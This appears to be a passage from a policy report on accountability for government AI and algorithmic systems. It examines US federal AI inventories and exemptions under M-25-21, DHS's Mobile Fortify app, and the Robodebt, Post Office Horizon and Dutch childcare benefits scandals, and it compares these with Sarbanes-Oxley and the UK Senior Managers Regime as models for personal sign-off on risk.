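In the United States, the best substitute is the inventory of AI uses that most federal agencies must publish each year. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer nine questions about safeguards for every high-impact use they have fully deployed. One question is whether the agency has completed an impact assessment, which the official who accepts the risk should sign. None of the nine covers whether that official signed, so an agency can answer them all without revealing whether anyone accepted the risk.

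### What American agencies report

In their 2025 inventories, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI and classified 445 of them as high-impact. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

Agencies may still have tested and assessed many of these systems. A blank can mean that nobody did the work, that it was under way, or that an office finished it and never filled in the form. Brookings notes that some offices were unsure what to report and in how much detail. One missing answer is enough to put a system among the 85%. The public inventories were due in January 2026, but agencies had until 3 April to document the safeguards, so some could truthfully have had nothing to report yet.

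The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, added the risk sections to its inventory around the April deadline and filled in all nine answers for 90 deployed high-impact uses. Some of that work had presumably been done before anyone entered it on the form.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the replies reporters got when they asked 28 agencies about the deadline. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that monitoring was unfinished and that nobody had completed the independent review. The Department of Labor said it had put every safeguard in place and had paused or stopped any use that fell short. The Environmental Protection Agency was still confirming the status of its systems, and its only deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.

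Several agencies reduced the number of systems that had to comply. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may be sensible corrections, since a program that drafts emails is rarely the basis for a decision about anyone, but they also let an agency report full compliance without adding any safeguards.

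Five large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security (DHS), had neither replied nor posted an update. DHS had been partly shut down for more than 50 days because of a budget dispute. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse, because people had known the deadline was coming.

The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, but in September 2026 its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them and had not convened its AI governance board, according to Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The agency had also left out of its inventory a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans, a use similar to the hypothetical fraud score. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed.

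The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. Its deputy chief information officer acknowledged that the agency had not completed every requirement and was still building the necessary structures. Until that work was finished, nobody could know whether "no high-impact uses" meant that the agency had looked and found none.

Inventories can omit much more than one pilot. Mackler cites records, released after a lawsuit, that show Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. The DHS update of July 2026 revealed that ICE had used a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, but FedScoop reports that the January inventory still listed it as not yet deployed. The questions about safeguards apply only to deployed systems, so listing a deployed system as not yet deployed also hides whether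 it has any safeguards.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Figures from Canada and the United Kingdom are hard to compare with the American ones because they count published documents rather than safeguards. When the Canadian government opened its public register of AI systems in November 2025, it listed more than 400 systems, but departments had published only a few dozen Algorithmic Impact Assessments. The difference greatly overstates how often departments broke the rules. Many of the registered systems translate text, search documents or support research, and play no part in decisions about individuals, so the directive does not require an assessment for them. Someone would have to check each system in the register to find out how many required assessments are missing.

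In Britain, 37% of the 87 public bodies that replied to a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023 said they were already using AI. A parliamentary committee reported that public bodies had published only 33 algorithmic transparency records by January 2025. Departments have published more since then, but the records name a responsible post without showing that anyone approved the tool. The number of missing approvals would therefore be unknown even if every record were published.

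### Mobile Fortify

US immigration agents use Mobile Fortify, a smartphone app, to photograph a person's face or capture fingerprints and compare them with government records. ICE and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), both part of DHS, began using it in May 2025. The technology comes from NEC, whose software South Wales Police had failed to check for bias.

The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If a search compared one photograph with all of them and wrongly matched one pair in 100 million, it would produce about 12 false matches on average. A real search may cover a small part of the databases and produce far fewer, but the agency needs to establish this before agents rely on a match in the street.

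Before the launch, DHS completed a privacy threshold analysis, a short review that determines whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, quotes the result in a letter signed with 24 other groups. According to the analysis, the app required an assessment, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient". EPIC dates the analysis to 12 May 2025, while Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* dates it to February.

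One of the existing documents, a 2019 assessment of an enforcement database, covered the collection of biometric data from people under investigation or subject to removal from the country. Agents can use Mobile Fortify on anybody they meet, and the threshold analysis allowed DHS to keep the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. The 2019 assessment may still have been useful on matters such as who can log in to the database, but it could hardly have addressed whether the government should photograph bystanders.

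Biometric Update adds that DHS policy calls for a full assessment of mobile apps that collect biometric and location data. In *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn't Do What DHS Says*, the technology blog Techdirt, a fierce critic of the department, quotes a WIRED investigation. WIRED reported that DHS could approve the app quickly because it had dismantled its central privacy reviews and quietly removed department-wide limits on face recognition.

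In January 2026, DHS listed the app in its inventory as deployed and high-impact for both ICE and CBP. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ICE had not finished its AI impact assessment or identified the app's potential effects. ICE was still developing its monitoring and had neither a fail-safe nor a way for people to appeal. Agents had been using the app for about eight months by then.

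M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys any high-impact system, and OMB issued the memorandum the month before agents began using the app. ICE could cite the memorandum's April 2026 deadline for documenting safeguards. The extra year makes sense for systems already running in April 2025, since it was too late to assess them before launch, but it is a weak excuse for a new system.

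DHS presents the app as a way to identify people, and its privacy officers considered the existing documents adequate. CBP, unlike ICE, said it had "sufficient monitoring protocols". DHS has declined to describe in detail the methods and tools its agents use. In the department's favour, the Government Accountability Office found in February that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). That finding concerned what the inventory had to include, and an entry can correctly state that an assessment is unfinished.

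Under M-25-21, ICE had to finish the missing safeguards by 3 April or stop using the Mobile Fortify app. DHS published no update until July, when it generally filled in the risk sections for its high-impact systems. FedScoop reported this about the systems in general, not Mobile Fortify specifically. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked what had happened between April and July to the systems that had lacked this information.

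DHS was meanwhile planning to issue the facial recognition app to local police, according to a department document that Anderson (2026) described in June in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. ICE doesn't control the training or supervision of local police, so an assessment written for federal agents would need at least a new section. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had still not met even the administration's own minimal standards of transparency.

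### Deciding that a system is not high-impact

Mobile Fortify drew attention partly because DHS admitted that it was high-impact. If an agency decides that a system is not high-impact, it can avoid all the safeguards, including the signature. M-25-21 also provides other lawful exceptions, some of which are much more trouble for the agency than others.

| Exception | Who decides | What the agency must disclose | Example |
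|---|---|---|---|
| The output is not a "principal basis" for a decision | An "appropriate agency official"; the Chief AI Officer can overrule | A public summary with reasons | 46 DHS uses in January 2026 |
| Pilot | The Chief AI Officer | An entry in the inventory, without the nine answers | ICE's licence-plate tool |
| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer in person | A report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary | A search tool at Los Alamos |
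| National security system | The agency, under a definition in law | No inventory entry | Unknown |

Under the "principal basis" test, an official can exempt even a use that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact, such as identifying suspects or helping to decide whom the government hires. The 2024 rules were stricter because they also covered systems that "significantly influence" an outcome.

This change probably removed some systems from the safeguards. Brookings could match just over 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it, while eight others gained one. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency justified the change by saying that the output was not a principal basis for a decision. The total number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, but their share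 of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. At the old share, agencies would have flagged about 600. Some of that difference may reflect a growing number of harmless office tools.

The downgraded systems include nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement, among them machine learning that helps FBI field offices sort threats. If the software ranks a genuine threat so low that no agent reads it, nobody corrects the ranking. The department could argue that agents, not the software, decide what to do about each threat, but this is true only of the threats they read. The same objection applies to any system that orders a queue, although the fraud score harms the people ranked at the top.

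DHS used this exception heavily in January 2026, classing 51 of its active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined" not to be. The 46 included ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool's output was only address data, but a wrong address could send officers to a stranger's home.

Some reclassifications come with even less explanation. In July, CBP downgraded a system for checking travellers' identities by phone. It gave no reason and deleted its published answers about safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with M-25-21, which requires agencies to publish a summary of each such decision and its justification, as far as the law allows. DHS did explain its downgrade of a visa database, saying that officers use it as an advanced search function. The department also raised one airport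 security tool from lower impact to high.

The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the US government, gave this exception its fullest defence in August 2026. Its memo to department heads, described in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026), treats most uses of AI to evaluate job applicants as not high-impact. Under M-25-21, a use of AI is not automatically exempt just because a human makes the decision. But the office argues that if an official independently reviews the data behind a recommendation, examines its logic and then adopts it, the official's own review becomes the justification for the decision.

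That argument would be convincing if officials reliably did such a review. However, participants in the University of Washington hiring experiment often followed racially biased advice. A busy recruiter who reads an AI summary of 300 applications may check the logic of very few of them. An agency that relies on this argument should therefore have to show that its recruiters catch bad recommendations, which is one of the things an impact assessment would have covered.

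ICE had an AI tool that scored job applicants' CVs. It labelled the tool high-impact in January and had retired it by July. Alder quotes Anex-Ries, who welcomed the memo's clear instructions but pointed out that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without making the decision. Under the memo, agencies may still use a system labelled high-impact, which somewhat weakens the case for avoiding the label.

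### Pilots, waivers and exclusions

An agency can run a pilot without the full safeguards if the Chief AI Officer certifies it and the pilot is "of limited scale and duration". The agency must still let people opt in or out where possible, and apply the safeguards where practicable. Agencies need pilots to collect realistic evidence for their impact assessments, which they could never do if they had to finish every safeguard first. The small trial of the fraud score with real investigators would probably count as such a pilot.

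M-25-21 sets no maximum number of people or months for a pilot, so a pilot can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. An agency can also call a system a pilot after it is already in use. ICE's licence-plate tool went into operation in September 2025. In July 2026, ICE relabelled it a pilot without explaining why, and removed its answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in progress". ICE may have cut the tool back to a genuine trial, but the inventory doesn't show whether it did.

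According to Brookings, nearly 60% of the AI uses for which agencies disclosed a stage in 2025 were pilots or still in development. Agencies had to provide the nine answers for few or none of these, so the public record contains the least information about systems when they would be easiest to change.

A waiver is much more demanding. The Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after assessing the system's risks and concluding in writing that the safeguard would make people less safe overall, weaken their rights, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify the waiver every year. OMB requires agencies to publish how many systems have waivers and how many safeguards they have waived for each, even when they keep the systems themselves secret.

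Perhaps as a result, agencies rarely use waivers. An agency that wants to avoid the safeguards has little reason to ask for a waiver when an official can write that the tool's output is not a principal basis for any decision. FedScoop found one waiver at the Department of Energy, which had waived the independent review for a tool that helps staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory find lessons in old documents, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

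DHS has since given itself a broader waiver power. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's new AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets its Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance of individuals. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that the officer can grant waivers with no expiry date, without an independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without telling Congress or the public.

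The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. For the safeguards in M-25-21, the officer should therefore still have to recertify each waiver yearly and report it to OMB. Bowman's criticism is strongest for the prohibitions DHS imposed on itself, because M-25-21 has no matching list of forbidden uses and requires reporting only for waivers of its own safeguards. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects that any competent officer could write a justification explaining away a conflict with other policies.

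In September, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and try to identify criminal or fraudulent behaviour before it happens. An ICE spokesperson said that any use of AI under the contract would be subject to the applicable governance and reporting requirements. ICE would also check the intended use against the directive, the spokesperson said, but that check could now result in a waiver.

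M-25-21 also does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. By law, these systems include those used for intelligence work, military command and weapons, but not for routine administration such as payroll. They have their own rules, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. But neither the intelligence agencies nor the Defense Department has to publish an inventory of individual uses, so outsiders cannot count the excluded systems or check whether each one qualifies for the exclusion.

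M-25-21 does not treat software as AI if humans wrote all of its rules. This exclusion is less obvious, but it may matter more to people who claim benefits. Michigan's averaging of wages over a whole quarter, for example, was a rule written by humans. Canada's directive would cover such a rule, but M-25-21 would not require an impact assessment or a signed risk acceptance from a US federal agency that used it today, even though the agency could accuse thousands of people of fraud.

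### When exceptions make sense

Certification rules need some flexibility, because switching a system off can also hurt people. The Coast Guard had a high-impact AI tool that looked for people in distress in the water, until DHS retired it in 2026. If the independent review of such a tool were late, a rigid rule could require crews to search without it. An appeal process would also make little sense for this kind of tool, because people in distress would probably want to be found.

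Safeguards also take time from a small number of experts. Brookings found that fewer than 3% of the technical jobs the US government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. If an agency treats an email assistant as high-impact, the statistician who reviews it has less time for the fraud score. Brookings also describes a risk-averse culture in which staff often need a supervisor's explicit permission to experiment. The personnel office argues that "overly cautious" agencies make hiring slower and worse by avoiding useful tools.

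These are good reasons to exempt particular systems from particular safeguards, but much weaker reasons for an exemption that is never publicly explained and never expires. The Coast Guard could justify a waiver in a paragraph. CBP presumably had a reason for downgrading its identity check, and publishing it would have taken an official less time than the original answers did. An agency could also give every pilot an end date and a maximum number of people, and have to end the pilot or complete the safeguards when it reached either limit.

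The present rules make the least visible exception the easiest to use. A waiver for the hypothetical fraud score would need the Chief AI Officer's personal decision, a report to OMB and a new certification every year, while a finding that the score "only orders the queue" needs a note from an appropriate official. A manager with a deadline will naturally prefer the note. The simplest correction would be to require the same annual certification for both.

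### Who makes an agency comply?

Enforcement depends mainly on what agencies report about themselves. OMB can question an agency in "periodic accountability reviews", but it learns about most systems from inventories that the agencies fill in. OMB may never ask about a system that an agency overlooks or wrongly decides is not high-impact. Mackler criticises DHS in particular because it decides for itself which systems are too sensitive to disclose.

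M-25-21 sets no fines. Its one severe penalty is that an agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks the required safeguards. The agency itself decides whether it has complied, and admitting that it hasn't could mean losing a tool its staff depend on. This weakens a penalty that is, on paper, stronger than a fine, which the agency would pay out of public money. The safest course for a manager is to leave the system running and write "in progress", because withdrawing the system or asking for a waiver would attract more attention.

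Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office can find problems that an agency missed or chose not to mention, as the Small Business Administration (SBA) inspector general did. They can recommend changes but cannot order an agency to switch off a system. The SBA inspector general will close its recommendations once managers supply evidence that they have carried them out. Congress can hold hearings or pass a law, and a House committee has advanced a bill that would require the SBA to report on its AI every year. A claimant whose payments have stopped would have to wait a long time for a remedy from auditors or Congress.

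The claimant also cannot ask a court to enforce the memorandum, which the Office of Management and Budget says "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone harmed by a system may be able to sue under another law, but not simply because nobody signed the impact assessment. An official who fails to sign therefore faces little risk of legal action from the people the signature was meant to protect.

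Inside the agency, the main overseer is the Chief AI Officer, whom M-25-21 also requires to "champion" the agency's AI goals. Combining these roles has some advantages. Programme managers are more likely to show their plans early to someone who wants to help them than to someone who can only refuse, and an officer who understands how staff use AI may notice dangers that a distant inspector would miss. But the roles conflict when a popular system is late with its safeguards, because the officer must then stop a project that advances the goals they are supposed to champion.

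OMB has a similar conflict. It urges agencies to be "forward-leaning and pro-innovation" and also polices the safeguards, so it has little incentive to embarrass an agency that adopted AI quickly. At DHS, the officer who oversees whether ICE has met the conditions for using Mobile Fortify is also responsible for promoting AI across the department, and under the new directive can waive the department's own rules for it.

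## What happens when a certificate proves wrong?

Officials who give false or careless assurances about a system rarely face a serious penalty, even when the system harms thousands of people. Public bodies in Australia, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands accused large numbers of people based on faulty software or unlawful methods. No single signed certificate covered any of these systems, but officials, experts or judges had vouched for each of them. Taxpayers have since paid most of the compensation.

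### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their tax records. The records gave only annual totals, so the Department of Human Services divided each total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight of the year. Michigan had made the same mistake when it averaged wages, but Australia averaged over a whole year. The department asked people to explain the difference and demanded money from those who could not.

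The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces how the legal warning about this method disappeared. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was separate from Human Services, obtained legal advice that averaging might be inconsistent with benefits law. On 12 February 2015 Human Services sent a briefing to the minister for social services, Scott Morrison. According to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, Human Services recognised in the briefing that averaging was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income and needed new legislation. The briefing also forecast 866,857 checks and savings of about $1 billion.

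Morrison told officials to develop the idea with Social Services. On 25 March, less than six weeks after the briefing, a cabinet committee approved the scheme as part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The proposal mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging. The Commission concluded in its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) that he knew this was untrue and meant to mislead them. If the scheme would not involve averaging, Social Services had no reason to keep insisting on new legislation.

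Two years later, officials misled an independent reviewer as well. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme after heavy public criticism. According to the Royal Commission, Social Services gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice together with newer, more favourable advice, and falsely said that Human Services had changed its plans in between. The Ombudsman depended on the departments for the facts, and in April 2017 found that the scheme complied with the law. The government stopped using averaged income as the sole basis for debts only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the method were unlawful.

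The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. It found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the proposal no longer needed legislation when it had not changed, according to The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023). Morrison completely rejected the finding.

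The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first decided to take no action. An inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and the Commission reopened the matter under a different official. In March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Withnell, for misleading Social Services, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, for misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the Commission attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) added that the investigation had shown his evidence about earlier income averaging to be truthful.

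Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution as a result. In a separate inquiry that ended in 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had together broken its code of conduct 97 times. Some of those still employed were fined or demoted, but the rules did not let it punish those who had left. Further penalties look unlikely because all the investigations the Royal Commission recommended are complete, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret Robodebt scandal report made public*.

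The government had unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed to pay $112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million. The refunds and compensation all came from public money.

### Horizon and the computer certificate

English law once required something close to a certificate before a court could rely on a computer. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer's output was inadmissible in criminal trials unless the party using it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it was wrong because of improper use of the computer. That party also had to show that the computer had been working properly at the time, or that any fault could not have affected the output.

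A prosecutor could prove this with a certificate signed by someone in a responsible position relating to the computer's operation. The signatory had to vouch for it only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but could go to prison for up to two years for signing a statement they knew to be false.

In practice the test was not very demanding. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Records Evidence*, the House of Lords held that a store detective could produce the rolls from a shop's computerised tills. The detective knew how staff used the tills but did not understand the technology.

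In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It argued that the section did not address the main source of errors, which was people entering the wrong data. It also thought the rule was becoming hard to satisfy, because someone with a printout often knew little about the computers that had produced it. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

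The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. The Law Gazette reports that between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon evidence.

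The Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable, and in some trials it used statements from a Fujitsu engineer. Fujitsu staff knew of faults that could affect branch accounts. In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that the engineer had not told the courts about faults he knew of. The engineer later told a public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. The Post Office did not disclose the barrister's advice to convicted subpostmasters until 2020, after the High Court had found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust.

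Many subpostmasters lost their savings, and some went to prison. Taxpayers have since funded more than £1 billion of compensation, and Fujitsu has acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money "to defend the indefensible", according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). By late 2025 the police had identified several suspects but had charged nobody.

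Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters. The certificate only had to be true to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief, so an honest manager who believed in Horizon could have signed it. The Post Office also used an earlier accounting program called Capture in the 1990s, while section 69 was in force. Campaigners say that Capture led to wrongful convictions too, and if they are right, section 69 did not prevent them.

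The rule might still have shortened the scandal. After the barrister's warning in 2013, the Post Office would have struggled to find an informed person willing to sign, and a refusal could have alerted the courts. Better disclosure might have done more, because a defendant can do more with a list of faults than with a certificate that everything works. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), which a group of lawyers and computer scientists prepared for the Ministry of Justice, proposes that prosecutors disclose records such as a list of the system's known errors.

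### Reform of the presumption

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69 outright, as Parallel Parliament records. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, supported admissibility requirements in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) and warned that AI made them more urgent.

Under a more flexible rule that Chakrabarti proposed in March, courts could accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or that nobody could reasonably challenge. In other cases they would have to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would have answered much of the practical objection to section 69, because prosecutors would not have had to prove that every phone and cash machine worked. But a defendant who could not examine a system might still have had no way to show what was wrong with it, a problem Baroness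 Kidron raised in the same debate.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister, who preferred to address the matter through court rules, according to Parallel Parliament. In a letter to one of the amendment's supporters, the minister acknowledged that other countries were stricter. In Germany, for example, systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output.

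The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes these rules, then considered a narrower change. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly. The Committee approved draft rules for consultation that would help courts apply existing law on hearsay. One provision of that law requires proof that information supplied by a person was accurate before a court relies on output that depends on it. That would help if a clerk had mistyped a figure, but much less if the subpostmaster had typed the right figure and the software had produced a false shortfall.

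The Committee made the Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026 in June and left the part on hearsay unchanged. No court rule has removed the presumption, so an English court can still begin by assuming that the software was right, even if nobody has ever certified it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority also paid childcare benefit. For years it demanded that families repay their entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors or suspected fraud. It chose some claims for closer inspection using a self-learning risk model that included nationality as one indicator.

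Responsibility for this was unusually widespread. Parliament passed a strict law, officials applied it harshly, and until October 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments. The judges endorsed that reading of the law but did not vouch for the risk model, which families could not see. In 2017 an internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, warned that the authority had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

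The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, mainly for unlawfully keeping and using data on nationality. Four months later it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for a secret list of suspected fraudsters, which had contained about 270,000 people. The second fine included €450,000, less than €2 for each person on the list, because the tax authority had waited more than a year to ask its own privacy officer for advice on the list's risk assessment.

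One part of the state paid these fines to another. They put the violations on record, but it is hard to see how they could deter an individual official. The political consequences were larger, though brief. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election two months later, and he formed another government. In December 2024, Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the families. The state is spending billions of euros on that compensation.

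### Why the people responsible seldom pay

It is much easier to prove that an official gave a false assurance than to prove that the official knew it was false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was sure that Withnell had deliberately misled Social Services about how the scheme worked, but it was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the cabinet committee. By then, colleagues might have persuaded him that the scheme was legal without a new law.

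Compelling witnesses to answer questions can also make a prosecution harder. The Commission had this power, but courts cannot use the key admissions it obtained as evidence in a criminal trial. A trial also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the Commission applied a lower standard. Without those admissions, the National Anti-Corruption Commission did not think there was enough evidence to refer either case to prosecutors. AAP's *Grossly disappointing Robodebt victim's despair* describes how this outcome dismayed a victim, but the compulsory inquiry probably revealed more than a criminal trial would have.

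Records can also be missing. Human Services hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help fix the scheme and paid in full, but never received the final report. The Royal Commission found that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, had told PwC not to provide it. Anti-corruption investigators later asked PwC for documents about such an instruction, but none of the eight it produced recorded one. The anti-corruption commission cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct.

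Senior people can say that they relied on specialists, and they often have to rely on them, since a minister cannot read the code behind a benefits system or settle every legal question personally. But a minister needs no technical knowledge to notice that a warning in February's briefing is missing from March's proposal. The two Australian inquiries disagreed about how much a minister in that position should have noticed. Whoever signs for the fraud score would be in a similar position if a reviewer's comment about seasonal workers disappeared from the final assessment with no record that anyone had tested it.

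Staff turnover makes the search harder still. Withnell stopped managing this kind of compliance work in early 2016 and left the department in 2017, two years before the Solicitor-General's advice. An official who signs off on a system may have left by the time its first errors reach a court. Turnover also adds to the problem of many hands, because each successor inherits a system that someone else approved.

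Immunity can rule out a case even when the facts are clear. In the United States, people who sue an official personally for damages generally have to show that the official violated a clearly established right. This is hard to show when the dispute is about a new algorithm, because few earlier cases will closely resemble it. Under Dutch case law, the state itself cannot be prosecuted. Dutch prosecutors announced in January 2021 that they would not bring charges over the childcare benefits, having found no evidence of deliberate crimes by individual officials.

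A certificate may also make no claim that could be proved false. For example, a US official may sign only to accept the remaining risk, and that statement is still true if the fraud score then leads to false accusations against thousands of people. If the certificate stated an error limit, investigators could compare it with the test results in the file, though they would still have to show what the signatory knew.

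### Company accounts and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Two private-sector regimes deal with these obstacles in different ways. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, whose leaders said they had not known what was in the books. Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after very few bankers were personally penalised for the financial crisis, and later extended it to most of the financial industry.

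| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Each senior manager, with a written list of responsibilities |
| What that person must do | Certify that, to their knowledge, the company's report has no material falsehoods, and that they have evaluated its controls | Certify that the report meets legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their own area |
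| What the authorities must prove | That the certificate was false; the required state of mind depends on the charge | That the person knew the report did not meet the requirements | That a breach occurred and the manager did not take reasonable steps |
| Penalty | Civil fines and a ban from running public companies | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years for a wilful offence | Fines and a ban from the industry |

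Section 302 makes it harder for executives to claim they didn't know. They must state that they have checked the procedures that bring information to them, and must tell the auditors about serious weaknesses in those procedures and any fraud by people with a significant role in them. An equivalent rule for the fraud score would require the manager to certify that somebody had tested it on seasonal workers and that the manager had seen the results.

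Section 906 has harsher penalties, but prosecutors still have to prove that the signer knew the certificate was wrong. Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive tried under it. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy said that subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

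It is unclear how much the signatures improved company accounts. Shortly before the Act passed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear to their accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that share prices hardly reacted to whether a company's executives certified on time, which suggests that investors learned little from it. But Beverly Hirtle found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their chief executives certified. Banks' accounts are particularly hard for outsiders to judge, so investors may have learned more from a signature.

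Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared the years before and after the Act and found that companies came to rely less on accounting adjustments to improve their profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. This fits the idea that people avoid whatever they might have to answer for and look for another way to reach the same target. The Act also changed auditing and internal controls, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the signature.

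### The "reasonable steps" test

Under the Senior Managers Regime, regulators can hold a manager responsible when a bank breaks the rules without showing that anyone lied. They identify who was responsible for that area and ask whether the manager did what a person in the post could reasonably be expected to do. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that a manager failed to take them.

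The closest case to a failed government system is that of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The platform was not ready, and many customers could not use their accounts. TSB had relied on a sister company to build and run it. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly, which included checking whether the supplier was ready. The regulator did not have to show that he had lied, and it could fine him after he had left the bank.

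Such fines have been rare, so the regime's influence probably comes more from the list of responsibilities than from punishment. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But firms have a reason to please their regulator, and the survey did not measure whether customers suffered fewer failures. In 2025 the government and regulators proposed reforms meant to halve the regime's administrative burden, which suggests the complaints about paperwork were partly justified.

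### Should governments copy these regimes?

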